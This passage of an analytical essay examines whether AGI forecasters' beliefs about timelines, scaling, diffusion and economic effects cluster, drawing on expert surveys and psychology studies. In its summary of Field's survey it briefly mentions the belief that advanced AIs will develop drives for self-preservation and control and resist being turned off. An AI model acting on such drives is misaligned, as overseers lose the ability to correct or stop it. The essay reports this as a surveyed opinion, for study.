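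How much the speed of AI adoption matters to a forecast depends on when the forecaster expects AGI. The money for the next two years of research is largely in place, so someone who expects an Automated Coder in 2028 has little reason to change that date if hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly. Erdil's argument from brain-sized computation depends far more on adoption. It assumes spending of $10 trillion a year on computing, about 76 times the present combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody is likely to spend that much unless AI is already earning a great deal.

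Slow adoption would also limit the data companies can learn from, including records of AI carrying out plans, which Erdil thought could give AI the agency it lacked. AI companies can produce some of that data themselves, especially for programming, because their own engineers use the models all day. For insurance claims or hospital administration, they need other organisations to let AI do the work and to share the records, which privacy rules may prevent even when the organisations are willing.

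## Do forecasters' beliefs cluster in surveys?

In principle, a forecaster could combine almost any view of scaling with almost any view of intelligence, missing capabilities or diffusion. Surveys can help show whether forecasters do this or whether most hold one of a few standard combinations of beliefs.

### What a survey would have to show

To show that these beliefs cluster, researchers would have to ask the same people about several of them, including when they expect AGI, and find that the answers correlate in the direction expected from the two familiar worldviews. For example, people who expect scaling to keep working should also tend to expect fast diffusion. A correlation between two nearly identical beliefs, such as high forecasts for two similar benchmarks, would be much weaker evidence.

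Researchers usually measure correlation with a number, R, that runs from −1 to 1. Suppose half of a group holds belief A and half holds belief B. If R is 0.25, then 62.5% of the people who hold A also hold B, compared with 37.5% of those who don't hold A. Guessing whether someone holds B from whether they hold A would be right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If R were 0.8, the guess would be right 90% of the time.

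The correlation should also hold among people with the same profession. At the invented conference of engineers and economists, R between beliefs about AGI and machine consciousness was 0.36, but it was zero within each profession. Someone who surveyed the two groups together could mistake a difference between professions for a worldview.

Even a strong correlation doesn't show that people fall into two camps, because most of them may be somewhere between the extremes. Careless answers and vague questions push the measured correlation towards zero, so the true correlation may be stronger.

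### Beliefs about AI as a tool or an agent

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements came from common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, so most concern danger and control rather than when AGI will arrive.

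Field drew a network of the statements with the strongest correlations, and connected two of them only if R was at least 0.25 and the result was statistically significant (p < 0.05). Two clusters emerged. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that

- future AIs will be tools without goals of their own;
- people generally overstate catastrophic risks;
- we can always turn off AIs that behave badly.

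People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to agree that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

The network is unlikely to be due to chance. If the nine statements were unrelated, we would expect fewer than one of their 36 pairs to reach an R of 0.25 in a sample of this size. But Field chose the statements for the network because they correlated most strongly, so it makes the beliefs look more closely connected than the full set of nine was. Answers about whether AIs might deserve moral concern, for example, correlated little with the other answers. The "agent" cluster contains only two of the nine statements. The clusters group statements rather than people, so they don't show how many people held all the beliefs in a cluster.

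The network leaves out the statement that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, though this statement is the closest to the belief in scaling. Only 27% of respondents agreed with the statement, but agreement varied by profession.

| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
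| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The safety researchers were more confident in existing methods, less inclined to think AGI was far away, and more worried, roughly as we would expect if these beliefs cluster. Academics and industry professionals gave similar answers. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so the comparison is weak evidence about safety researchers in general.

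The survey's "timelines" variable records when respondents thought people *should* build AGI, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible". Field found that those who wanted AGI sooner were more likely to hold the "tool" beliefs. Those who wanted it soon gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it. This doesn't mean that people with "tool" beliefs expected AGI sooner. The safety researchers were the least likely to think AGI was too distant to worry about, yet most wanted to build it "eventually, but not soon".

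Field also randomly assigned each participant to read one of four short passages and then rate the statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to show that the passages had any effect. Field takes the lack of a clear change as evidence that coherent worldviews exist. This evidence is weak, because each passage took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 per passage. The experiment also can't show whether one belief depends on another, since that would require a passage that clearly changed at least one of them.

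About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied. People already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, and they may also have more settled opinions about it. If so, the correlations would be weaker among AI researchers in general.

### Expected dates and benchmark scores

The AI Digest surveyed 421 people about AI progress in 2025 and asked when they expected AI that outdoes human workers at every task. Epoch AI reported that people who gave earlier dates also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. This is direct evidence that two of the linked beliefs are correlated, although both concern the pace of technical progress.

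The AI Digest recruited most of the forecasters through X and its own newsletter. Half of them expected such an AI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Of the 73% who reported some experience in AI, four-fifths had five years or less. Comparisons within the survey are therefore between people with short timelines and people with slightly longer ones, and few respondents expected AGI after 2050.

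People who gave earlier and later dates for AGI were about equally accurate on the benchmark questions. The earlier group's average score was −0.014 and the later group's was 0.059, where higher is better and individuals ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a difference at least this large 39% of the time.

One likely reason is that the typical forecast was too low on some tests and too high on others. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skill, was 62%, and the best result was 82%. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix problems in real software, the median was 88% and the result was 80.9%. Higher forecasts would generally have been more accurate on Cybench and less accurate on SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters who expected faster progress and those who expected slower progress could therefore each point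 to a success, and neither group had much reason to change its forecast of AGI.

### Disagreement about capability and about its effects

Economists' forecasts fit the idea of a single bundle much less well. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected detailed forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants spent an average of about eight hours on the survey.

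Participants considered three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone had adopted it. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid one, no human freelance programmer can outperform it, and it finishes years of research in months or even days. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Their median forecasts of American economic growth in the five years to 2030 were 2.0% a year in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one.

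The researchers then asked how much of the variation in the economists' growth forecasts came from disagreement about AI, and how much from disagreement about its effects. They worked it out as follows:

1. Each economist gave a median, a low and a high figure for growth, once overall and once assuming the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of figures.
2. An economist's overall forecast is a weighted mix of what they expect with and without rapid progress. The researchers used this to calculate what the economist must expect if progress is slow or moderate, and removed forecasts that contradicted one another.
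3. They pooled all the curves into one distribution, which covers every growth rate the group considers possible. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is about 2.2.
4. They divided this variance by scenario, and then by forecaster, using a rule that statisticians call the law of total variance:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the groups' averages

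The result for growth to 2030 was

100% = 78.7% + 16.1% + 4.9% + 0.3%

where

- 78.7% is each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario;
- 16.1% is disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario;
- 4.9% is each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur;
- 0.3% is disagreement between economists about how likely the rapid scenario is.

The economists' disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI capability was about 50 times as large as their disagreement about capability itself. Both were much smaller than the economists' own uncertainty, which accounted for almost 84% of the total.

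The method can give the opposite result. Karger and colleagues give an example of two hypothetical forecasters who expect similar growth in each scenario but assign probabilities of 40% and 10% to rapid progress. Disagreement about capability then accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about effects accounts for 3%. The real economists did not show this pattern for any of the outcomes below.

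| Economists' forecasts | Own uncertainty | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth to 2030 | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Economic growth around 2050 | 80.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | 88.2% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth, 2050 | 80.8% | 19.0% | 0.1% |

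### Why the capability figure is so small

The capability part of the variance equals

(variance of the economists' probabilities for rapid progress) × (extra growth expected from rapid progress)²

The published figures imply that the economists' probabilities typically differed from their average by about 8 percentage points, and that the group expected rapid progress to add about one percentage point to growth. Squaring and multiplying these figures gives 0.08² × 1² = 0.0064, or 0.3% of 2.2. The result is small because the economists gave fairly similar probabilities and expected rapid progress to change growth only modestly.

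If half of the panel had given rapid progress a 10% chance and the other half 90%, the same formula would give 0.4² × 1² = 0.16, less than half of the 0.36 from disagreement about effects. If the group had also expected rapid progress to add two points to growth instead of one, the result would be 0.4² × 2² = 0.64. A panel with more extreme opinions could therefore disagree mainly about capability.

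This helps to explain why the economist Tom Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. Karger and colleagues quote him as saying, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks people mainly disagree about how fast capabilities will improve, rather than about AI's current economic impact, how quickly it will spread, or how easily its services can replace human ones. Some published forecasts fit his account. Forecasters who predict explosive growth and those who predict almost none often accept similar economic theory but apply it to AI systems with very different capabilities. Few people in the survey were that far apart, and the researchers concede that even their rapid scenario may not capture what the most bullish people in the industry expect.

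The researchers mention other reasons for caution. Each scenario combined intellectual work with robotics, so two economists who both imagined "rapid" progress might have assumed different AI capabilities. Some of the apparent disagreement about AI's effects would then be disagreement about its capabilities. The researchers think this was a minor problem, because participants who departed from the description usually did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in intellectual work and slower progress in robotics. Participants also saw charts of past growth while they answered, which may have kept their forecasts close to historical rates.

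Two features of the design may also have made disagreement about capability look smaller. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, although the economists disagreed most about the slow one. The middle half of their probabilities for it ranged from 17% to 60%. But the expected difference in growth between the two scenarios is only about 0.6 points, so separating them would probably shift only one or two percentage points of the variance. The questionnaire also showed all the economists an earlier expert panel's predictions about the three scenarios, which could have drawn their probabilities together.

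The sample is another limitation. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (3%) completed the survey, and some of those did not meet the criteria. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers gave extra weight to underrepresented groups, but this can't correct for differences in opinion between people with the same experience and location.

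### Do believers in rapid progress expect larger effects?

The variance calculation compares how much people disagree on two questions, but it doesn't show whether the same people are optimistic about both. Two beliefs can be perfectly correlated even if people differ much more on one than on the other. Karger and colleagues tested for this link in an appendix. They split each group at the median probability for the rapid scenario, then compared how much growth the two halves expected *if* that scenario occurred.

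| Median growth forecast if progress is rapid | To 2030: less likely to expect it | To 2030: more likely to expect it | Around 2050: less likely to expect it | Around 2050: more likely to expect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 3.6% | 4.0% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| General public | 4.0% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% |

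The people more likely to expect rapid progress forecast higher growth in only two of the eight comparisons. If beliefs about capability and economic effects went together, they should have done so in all eight. The professional groups are small (the economists split into 37 and 29 for 2030) and the forecasts within them overlap heavily, so the individual differences mean little. But a strong positive link seems unlikely to have produced this table.

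Economists who thought rapid progress more likely had slightly higher overall forecasts for growth to 2030, at 2.6% compared with 2.2%. This gap could arise even if they all held the same theory of how AI affects an economy, because anyone who expects rapid progress to raise growth should forecast more growth when they think rapid progress is more likely.

Beliefs about different economic effects did go together. Assuming rapid AI progress, economists who expected growth of at least 5% to 2030 gave a median forecast that 46.6% of adults would be in the labour force in 2050, compared with 58% among the other economists. The gap was wider among superforecasters, at 30% and 59%, though only ten of them were in the high-growth group. So forecasters may hold a linked set of beliefs about how strongly a capable AI would change the economy, but these seem largely separate from their beliefs about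 how soon such an AI will exist.

A comparison with LEAP, whose members answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, supports the same conclusion. The median economist in LEAP gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice as much as the median economist in the main survey, but both groups' median forecast for growth to 2030 was 2.5%.

### Disagreement among the LEAP experts

LEAP is better suited to studying bundles of beliefs because the same people answer new questions every month. The panel began in June 2025 with 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their forecasts in writing.

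Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the variation to differences between experts, a much larger share than in the economists' growth forecasts. The choice of questions probably explains some of this gap. Recessions and wars affect growth and are hard for anyone to predict, while many LEAP questions concern AI more directly.

The 51% shows that experts disagree, but not that their disagreements follow a pattern. For instance, a quarter of the experts gave more than an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, while another quarter gave less than 30%. On a separate question, a quarter expected drugs discovered by AI to bring in more than half of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, and a quarter expected less than 10%. If the same people gave the high forecasts on both questions, that would be evidence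 that their beliefs cluster. But the overall split between disagreement and uncertainty could still be 51% to 49% even if experts' answers to the two questions were unrelated.

In LEAP, differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant. This counts against the idea that each profession has its own worldview about AI. It doesn't contradict Field's results, because Field found a contrast between safety researchers and everyone else, and LEAP did not treat safety researchers as a separate group.

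One LEAP question deserves less weight than it has received. The original report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The pseudonymous writer titotal pointed out that panelists had actually estimated what *percentage of the panel* would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. The two numbers can differ. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 10% would choose it even if it didn't. The panelist's expected percentage is then

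0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

It is also unclear which question respondents thought they were answering, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The LEAP team corrected the report and replied that none of their main findings depended on this question. They defended the format because they can later check a prediction about the panel's votes. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious, since it included household robots that can load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected less progress had no suitable option.

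Karger and colleagues worded the question more clearly, asking for the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice among a panel of experts. Their figures for disagreement about capability therefore still include some disagreement about how a future panel would judge that capability.

### How tight the bundle is, and among whom

None of these surveys covers the whole bundle. The table shows which parts the researchers tested.

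| Beliefs compared | People surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI is controllable, and how dangerous it is | AI researchers and engineers | Correlated, with R of at least 0.25 for the links in the network |
| When human-level AI will arrive, and benchmark scores a year ahead | Mostly followers of the AI Digest | Earlier dates went with higher scores |
| How likely rapid progress is, and how much growth it would bring | Economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public | No consistent link |
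| How much growth rapid progress would bring, and how many people would still work | The same four groups | Higher growth went with fewer people working |
| What intelligence is or how much structure is innate, and when AGI will arrive | Nobody | Untested |

Beliefs correlated more clearly when they concerned similar subjects. The weakest link was between fast technical progress and powerful economic effects, which is the link that matters most to the idea of two opposed worldviews. Two separate scales would fit these results better than one, the first for how fast a person thinks AI will improve and the second for how much they think it would change the economy. *AI 2027* would rank high on both, while the people Cotra describes, who expect AGI soon but slow change afterwards, would rank high only on the first.

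These beliefs may still be closely linked among people who write about AGI for a living, since they may have worked much harder to make their beliefs consistent. A survey of economists or generalist forecasters would include only a handful of them. The AI Digest survey comes closest to sampling that community, but it had no questions about diffusion in general or the nature of intelligence.

LEAP could test the idea much better. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying scores that explain the correlations among many answers. It could show whether LEAP's experts differ mainly along one dimension, along two, or in no simple way, but nobody appears to have published such an analysis. To cover the whole bundle of beliefs, the panel would also have to answer some questions about intelligence and innate structure, which would fit in a single monthly survey.

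## Why the beliefs go together

Even a complete survey would show only which beliefs go together, not why. Suppose it found that people who expect AGI soon also expect AI to spread quickly through the economy. Some may have inferred one belief from the other. Some may hold both because of a common cause, such as a general view that the world can change fast. Others may have adjusted their separate judgements to fit a conclusion they favour, which is motivated coherence. The pattern could also come from selection, if people who already think alike enter the same field and read the same sources. All four explanations could apply to a single forecaster.

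### Inference

One belief is a reason for another if it makes the other more probable, given everything else the person thinks. For example, a forecaster who expects good automated researchers has a reason to expect capable household robots sooner, but only if she also thinks a shortage of research is holding robotics back. Someone who blames a shortage of data from the physical world can also expect good automated researchers without expecting the robots any sooner. Reasoning from one belief to another therefore produces a correlation mainly among people who share the belief that connects them.

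It also works in both directions. Suppose she gives automated researchers by 2035 a 40% chance. She puts the chance of household robots by then at 50% if the researchers arrive and 20% if they don't, or 32% overall. If she then learns only that the robots have arrived, her probability for the researchers should rise to

(0.4 × 0.5) / 0.32 = 0.625

or about 63%. Reasoning backwards from a result to what would explain it is perfectly sound, so long as she has independent evidence for the result.

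### A common cause

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach worked out how a common cause should affect a correlation in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956 after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates his idea with a theatre troupe. The leading man and leading lady each fall ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. The difference arises because they eat at the same restaurants, which sometimes serve tainted food, not because one infects the other.

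If C is a common cause of A and B, Reichenbach's condition is that

P(A and B, given C) = P(A given C) × P(B given C)

and that the same holds when C is absent. Once we know whether the food was tainted, one actor's illness tells us nothing more about the other's. Reichenbach said that C "screens off" A from B. C must also make both A and B more likely, and these requirements together guarantee that A and B are correlated overall.

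A forecaster's beliefs about AI may have a common cause, such as a view of how fast the world usually changes or of how far to trust arguments with many steps. In a 2023 experiment about AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute found that sceptics and concerned experts differed on both. Distrust of long arguments could lower several forecasts at once, even on unrelated subjects. If an argument has five independent steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 59%.

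The table shows an invented group of 200 forecasters, half of whom think the world can change quickly.

| View of change | Expect fast diffusion, among those who expect AGI by 2035 | Expect fast diffusion, among those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| The world can change quickly | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| The world usually changes slowly | 6 of 30 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| Everyone | 62 of 110 (56%) | 28 of 90 (31%) |

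In the whole group, people who expect AGI by 2035 are much more likely than the others to expect fast diffusion. Within each row above that, they are no more likely to expect it than the others in the same row, so the view of change accounts for the entire correlation.

A general outlook can influence many beliefs and still leave them looking almost unrelated, because only a strong common cause produces a noticeable correlation. In this group, the view of change shifts each belief by 50 percentage points, yet the correlation R is only 0.25. If it shifted each by 20 points and half the group held each belief, R would be 0.04, which is too small for a survey of a few hundred people to distinguish from zero.

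A researcher who tests for screening off can be misled by correlation that remains because the survey measured only one of two common causes, or measured the right cause too crudely. Suppose a hundred people think change is usually fast, and 80% of them hold each of two beliefs. Another hundred think it is moderately fast, and 40% of them hold each. The beliefs are unrelated within each group, but if a questionnaire put all 200 people under "fast", 67% of those who hold one belief would hold the other, compared with 50% of those who don't.

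Passing the test doesn't prove a common cause either. People might come to expect AGI soon, conclude from this that the world can change quickly, and then expect fast diffusion. Their view of change would also screen off the other two beliefs from each other, but as a step between them rather than a common cause.

Some correlations need no psychological explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dart thrown at a board on which one region lies inside another. Hitting the inner region is correlated with hitting the outer one because the regions overlap. Beliefs can overlap in the same way. Anyone who thinks AGI is likely by 2030 must think it at least as likely by 2040.

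### Coherence around a verdict

The best evidence that people adjust separate judgements to fit a conclusion comes from an invented lawsuit. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 54 students to judge a libel case. A struggling software company called Quest sues an investor, Jack Smith, who posted a gloomy message about it on the Internet shortly before it went bankrupt. The two sides disagree about six things:

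- whether the message was well founded;
- whether it caused the collapse;
- whether Smith acted out of spite;
- whether he broke a company regulation;
- whether society should regulate speech on the Internet;
- whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, to which libel law applies, or a telephone system, to which it does not.

The students first rated similar questions on their own, with different companies and people, on a scale from −5 to 5. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the six points again. Holyoak and Simon excluded six students who had changed their minds about the verdict, which left 48.

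At first the six opinions were mostly unrelated to one another and to the eventual verdict. Of the 21 correlations among the opinions and the verdict, two were significantly positive. After the verdict, 20 were. The average rating, where positive numbers favour Quest, went from 0.37 to 1.42 among students who decided for Quest and from −0.20 to −1.56 among those who decided for Smith. Students had at first rated the two comparisons for the Internet independently, but these ratings became negatively correlated, with an R of −0.65. Although the students split almost evenly, 26 to 22, three-quarters of them chose one of the top two levels of confidence on a five-point scale.

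The students' opinions shifted before they gave a verdict, so the change did not come from defending one already given. Some students rated the arguments while waiting for another judge's decision, and their opinions had already shifted. But these students had just stated which way they were leaning, so Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, asked half of another 50 students to rate the arguments before stating any leaning. Their opinions still shifted. In further experiments, opinions shifted even when students had only been told to memorise or understand the case.

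"Motivated" may therefore be too strong a word here. The students had nothing to gain from either verdict, and some weren't trying to reach one. People seem to make confusing arguments fit together as they come to understand them. Wanting a particular answer might affect which verdict the arguments come to support, but these experiments did not test that.

A later experiment by Holyoak and Simon changed one belief and measured the rest. Half of 64 students read that Smith had a history of constructive criticism, and half that he had a history of harming companies. The other facts were the same. Quest won 28% of verdicts in the first group and 78% in the second. The two groups' opinions on points other than Smith's motive had been nearly equal beforehand, at 0.01 and −0.27, but ended at −0.71 and 0.93.

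Part of this shift could be ordinary inference. A man with a record of libelling companies is more likely to have written an unfounded message, so a student who thinks worse of him should also doubt the message. But his record has no bearing on whether the Internet resembles a newspaper. Opinions on that question and on regulating speech moved in the expected direction, but the changes were not statistically significant on their own. Holyoak and Simon also found that models in which Smith's credibility directly affected several arguments fit the data less well than a model in which the effect spread through the verdict. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study had just 64 students.

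The abstract of *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports similar shifts in another legal case. The shifts took the same form when the researchers changed the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof. When participants changed their preferred decision, they also changed how they evaluated the facts.

### The affect heuristic

Feelings might have the same effect as a verdict. The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge something by their overall feeling about it instead of weighing its particular merits. If they use it to judge a technology's risks and benefits, they will tend to see technologies they like as safe and useful, and those they dislike as dangerous and useless. In reality, risk and benefit are, if anything, positively related, because people seldom tolerate an activity that is dangerous and useless.

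*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) first tested this with time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis. Fifty-four Australian students rated 23 technologies and activities, and about half had only 5.2 seconds for each rating. For a typical item, the correlation between judged risk and judged benefit was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others.

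In their second study, American students read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. For example, students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits.

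Individual results varied a lot around the averages. Half of the texts changed the rating they addressed in the intended direction. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, after registering their plan in advance. The replication succeeded, with one exception.

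| What people read | Rating the text did not address | Average change on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

The affect heuristic implies that the last figure should be positive, because people who hear that a technology has little use should like it less and so think it riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that the text may not have aroused much feeling, or that people know useless technologies are seldom very dangerous. They also note that neither study shows that feelings caused the other changes. People may simply read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good".

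These experiments tested students or online volunteers, not AI forecasters. The participants judged unfamiliar material in under an hour, while some forecasters have argued about AGI for decades. Liking or disliking AI also couldn't produce all the linked beliefs about timelines, since people who expect AGI soon include both some who long for it and some who dread it. Feelings could more plausibly explain beliefs about danger and control. In Field's survey, for instance, people who wanted AGI sooner tended to think AI was controllable. But inference would explain that just as well, since anyone who thinks AI is safe has a good reason to want it.

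### Selection

Two beliefs can go together in a survey because of who was surveyed, even if neither belief influences the other. Suppose that half of a population of 400 people expect AGI soon and half think AI is dangerous. If the two beliefs are unrelated, 100 people hold both, 100 hold neither, and 100 hold each one alone. A conference on AI safety then attracts 40 of the people who hold both and 10 from each of the other three groups. Of the 50 attendees who expect AGI soon, 80% think AI is dangerous, compared with half of the other 20. A survey at the conference would find a clear correlation that doesn't exist in the population.

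Selection can also hide a correlation. If people who expect both little progress and small effects skip a survey, it lacks the answers that would have shown these low expectations go together. This may be one reason Karger and colleagues found no consistent link between beliefs about AI progress and beliefs about its effects on growth. Their survey took a working day, and people who consider AI a passing fashion had little reason to take part.

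What people read after they enter a field can change their beliefs further. Field asked AI experts how well they knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of those who knew it well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come partly from not knowing the research. An equally plausible explanation is that people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about supervising it. The survey measured knowledge and opinion at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

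People's views are shaped by their colleagues as well as by what they read. In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, both sceptics and concerned experts thought it would be highly informative to learn whether their peers had changed their minds. The researchers think both groups would be more likely to treat such a change as a sign of important new evidence than to simply follow their peers.

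### How to tell the explanations apart

Three kinds of data would help: partial correlations, dated records of what people believed, and experiments that change one belief and measure the others.

| Explanation | Correlation between two beliefs | Order of change | When an experiment changes one belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Remains after allowing for general outlook | The reason changes before what rests on it | Beliefs it supports change, and unrelated ones don't |
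| Common cause | Disappears after allowing for the cause | The underlying assumption changes first | Others change only if the underlying assumption does |
| Motivated coherence | Strongest for beliefs that help the favoured conclusion | The conclusion forms early, and the judgements follow | Unrelated beliefs on the same side change too |
| Selection | Disappears among people who entered the same way | Beliefs come before joining the field | Others stay as they were |

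A partial correlation is the correlation left between A and B after removing what a third variable, C, predicts about each:

partial R = (R_AB − R_AC × R_BC) / √[(1 − R_AC²)(1 − R_BC²)]

In the hypothetical group of 200 forecasters, the correlation (R) between expecting AGI and expecting fast diffusion is 0.25, and each has a correlation of 0.50 with the view of change. The numerator of the partial correlation is therefore 0.25 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0, as it should be if the view of change is their only common cause.

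Evidence about which belief changed first needs to be recorded at the time. In the last experiment by Holyoak and Simon, students tried to recall their original ratings about half an hour later. Their recollections had drifted towards their new opinions, which predicted those recollections better than the original ratings did. A forecaster who sincerely remembers believing in scaling before she shortened her timeline may therefore have the order wrong. Dated, published forecasts are more trustworthy than memory, as are panels in which the same people answer the same questions repeatedly.

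An experiment would be the strongest test. Researchers could give half of a group of AI forecasters a real finding that hospitals are adopting AI faster than expected. They would then ask the whole group about economic growth, which the finding bears on, and about whether grid puzzles measure intelligence, which it doesn't. If the finding also changed answers about the puzzles, inference could hardly be the reason. The researchers should also ask how fast the world usually changes. Someone unsure about this might reasonably take the finding as a sign that change is faster than she thought and revise several forecasts, but someone already certain would have no such reason to revise them.

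### What is known about AI forecasters

Inference is the explanation with the most direct support, though only for a few people. Lifland and colleagues revised their dates in November using an explicit model that links faster AI research to the milestones that follow. The 2025 survey of 18 forecasters gives weaker support, since only its superforecasters clearly connected research automation with faster progress. People may also end up drawing different conclusions from the ones they say they would.

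The evidence for a common cause is mixed. If a general belief in slow change shaped all of a person's forecasts, it should lower both her probability of rapid AI progress and the growth she expects from it. Karger and colleagues found no such pattern. They did find a link between expecting high growth and expecting fewer people to work, which might reflect a shared assumption about how easily machines replace people. Forecasters might equally be inferring one from the other, since an economy that needs fewer workers has less to slow its growth. A strong outlook that shapes every answer seems unlikely among economists, but the study would not have detected an influence as weak as the one in the 20-point example above.

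Nobody appears to have published the partial correlations that would help settle this. A survey designed to produce them would need to include questions about the pace of change and about long arguments, as well as about AI. Researchers could start testing for selection by recalculating the correlations in Field's existing data for academics alone, who made up two-thirds of the respondents. If beliefs about control and danger were no longer linked, differences between professions would probably explain the original link.

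There is no direct evidence for or against motivated coherence among AI forecasters. Field's reading passages changed opinions too little to show whether a change in one belief spreads to others. Coppock and Green found that a change in one political opinion barely affects related ones, which seems to conflict with the legal experiments, but the tasks differed. The students in the legal experiments had a single case in which every argument supported one side or the other, while Coppock and Green's participants answered questions about separate policies. Forecasters who read debates between two camps may be more like the students. If so, presenting AI as a contest between two worldviews could itself make people's beliefs more coherent. Researchers could test this guess by giving two groups the same arguments and naming the camps for only one group.

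### Whether a motivated origin makes a belief false

How someone came to hold a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. A student who decided that Smith's message was well founded because she wanted him to win might still be right about the message. Motives are also easy to find on every side. An employee of an AI company may gain money and importance if AGI is near, and a scholar whose reputation rests on doubting it may lose both. If motives refuted beliefs, the employee's belief that AGI will arrive by 2035 and the scholar's belief that it won't would both be false, which is impossible.

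When someone believes something because she has a motive to, her belief is weaker evidence for other people. If she would have predicted early AGI whatever the facts were, we learn nothing about the facts from her prediction. Her arguments may still be good, and others can check them without knowing why she made them.

When a forecaster adjusts her beliefs to agree with each other, they provide less evidence together than they would if she had judged each separately. Suppose she offers five reasons to expect AGI soon, and each is twice as likely to look convincing if AGI is near as if it isn't. If she judged them independently, they would turn even odds into 32 to 1, or 97%. If she judged only one on its merits and adjusted the other four to agree with it, they would justify only 2 to 1, or 67%. The five reasons would look equally convincing to a reader in either case. Selection causes a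 similar problem across people, since a hundred experts who joined a field because they already agreed provide much less evidence than a hundred who reached their views independently.

The forecaster can't rely on her own feeling of certainty either. If Quest's lawsuit had one correct verdict, at most 54% of the students reached it, since they split 26 to 22, yet 75% were highly confident. Arguments that have come to fit one another feel convincing whether or not they fit the facts, so the better check is a judgement she recorded before she knew which side it would help.

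## Why changing one belief barely moves the date

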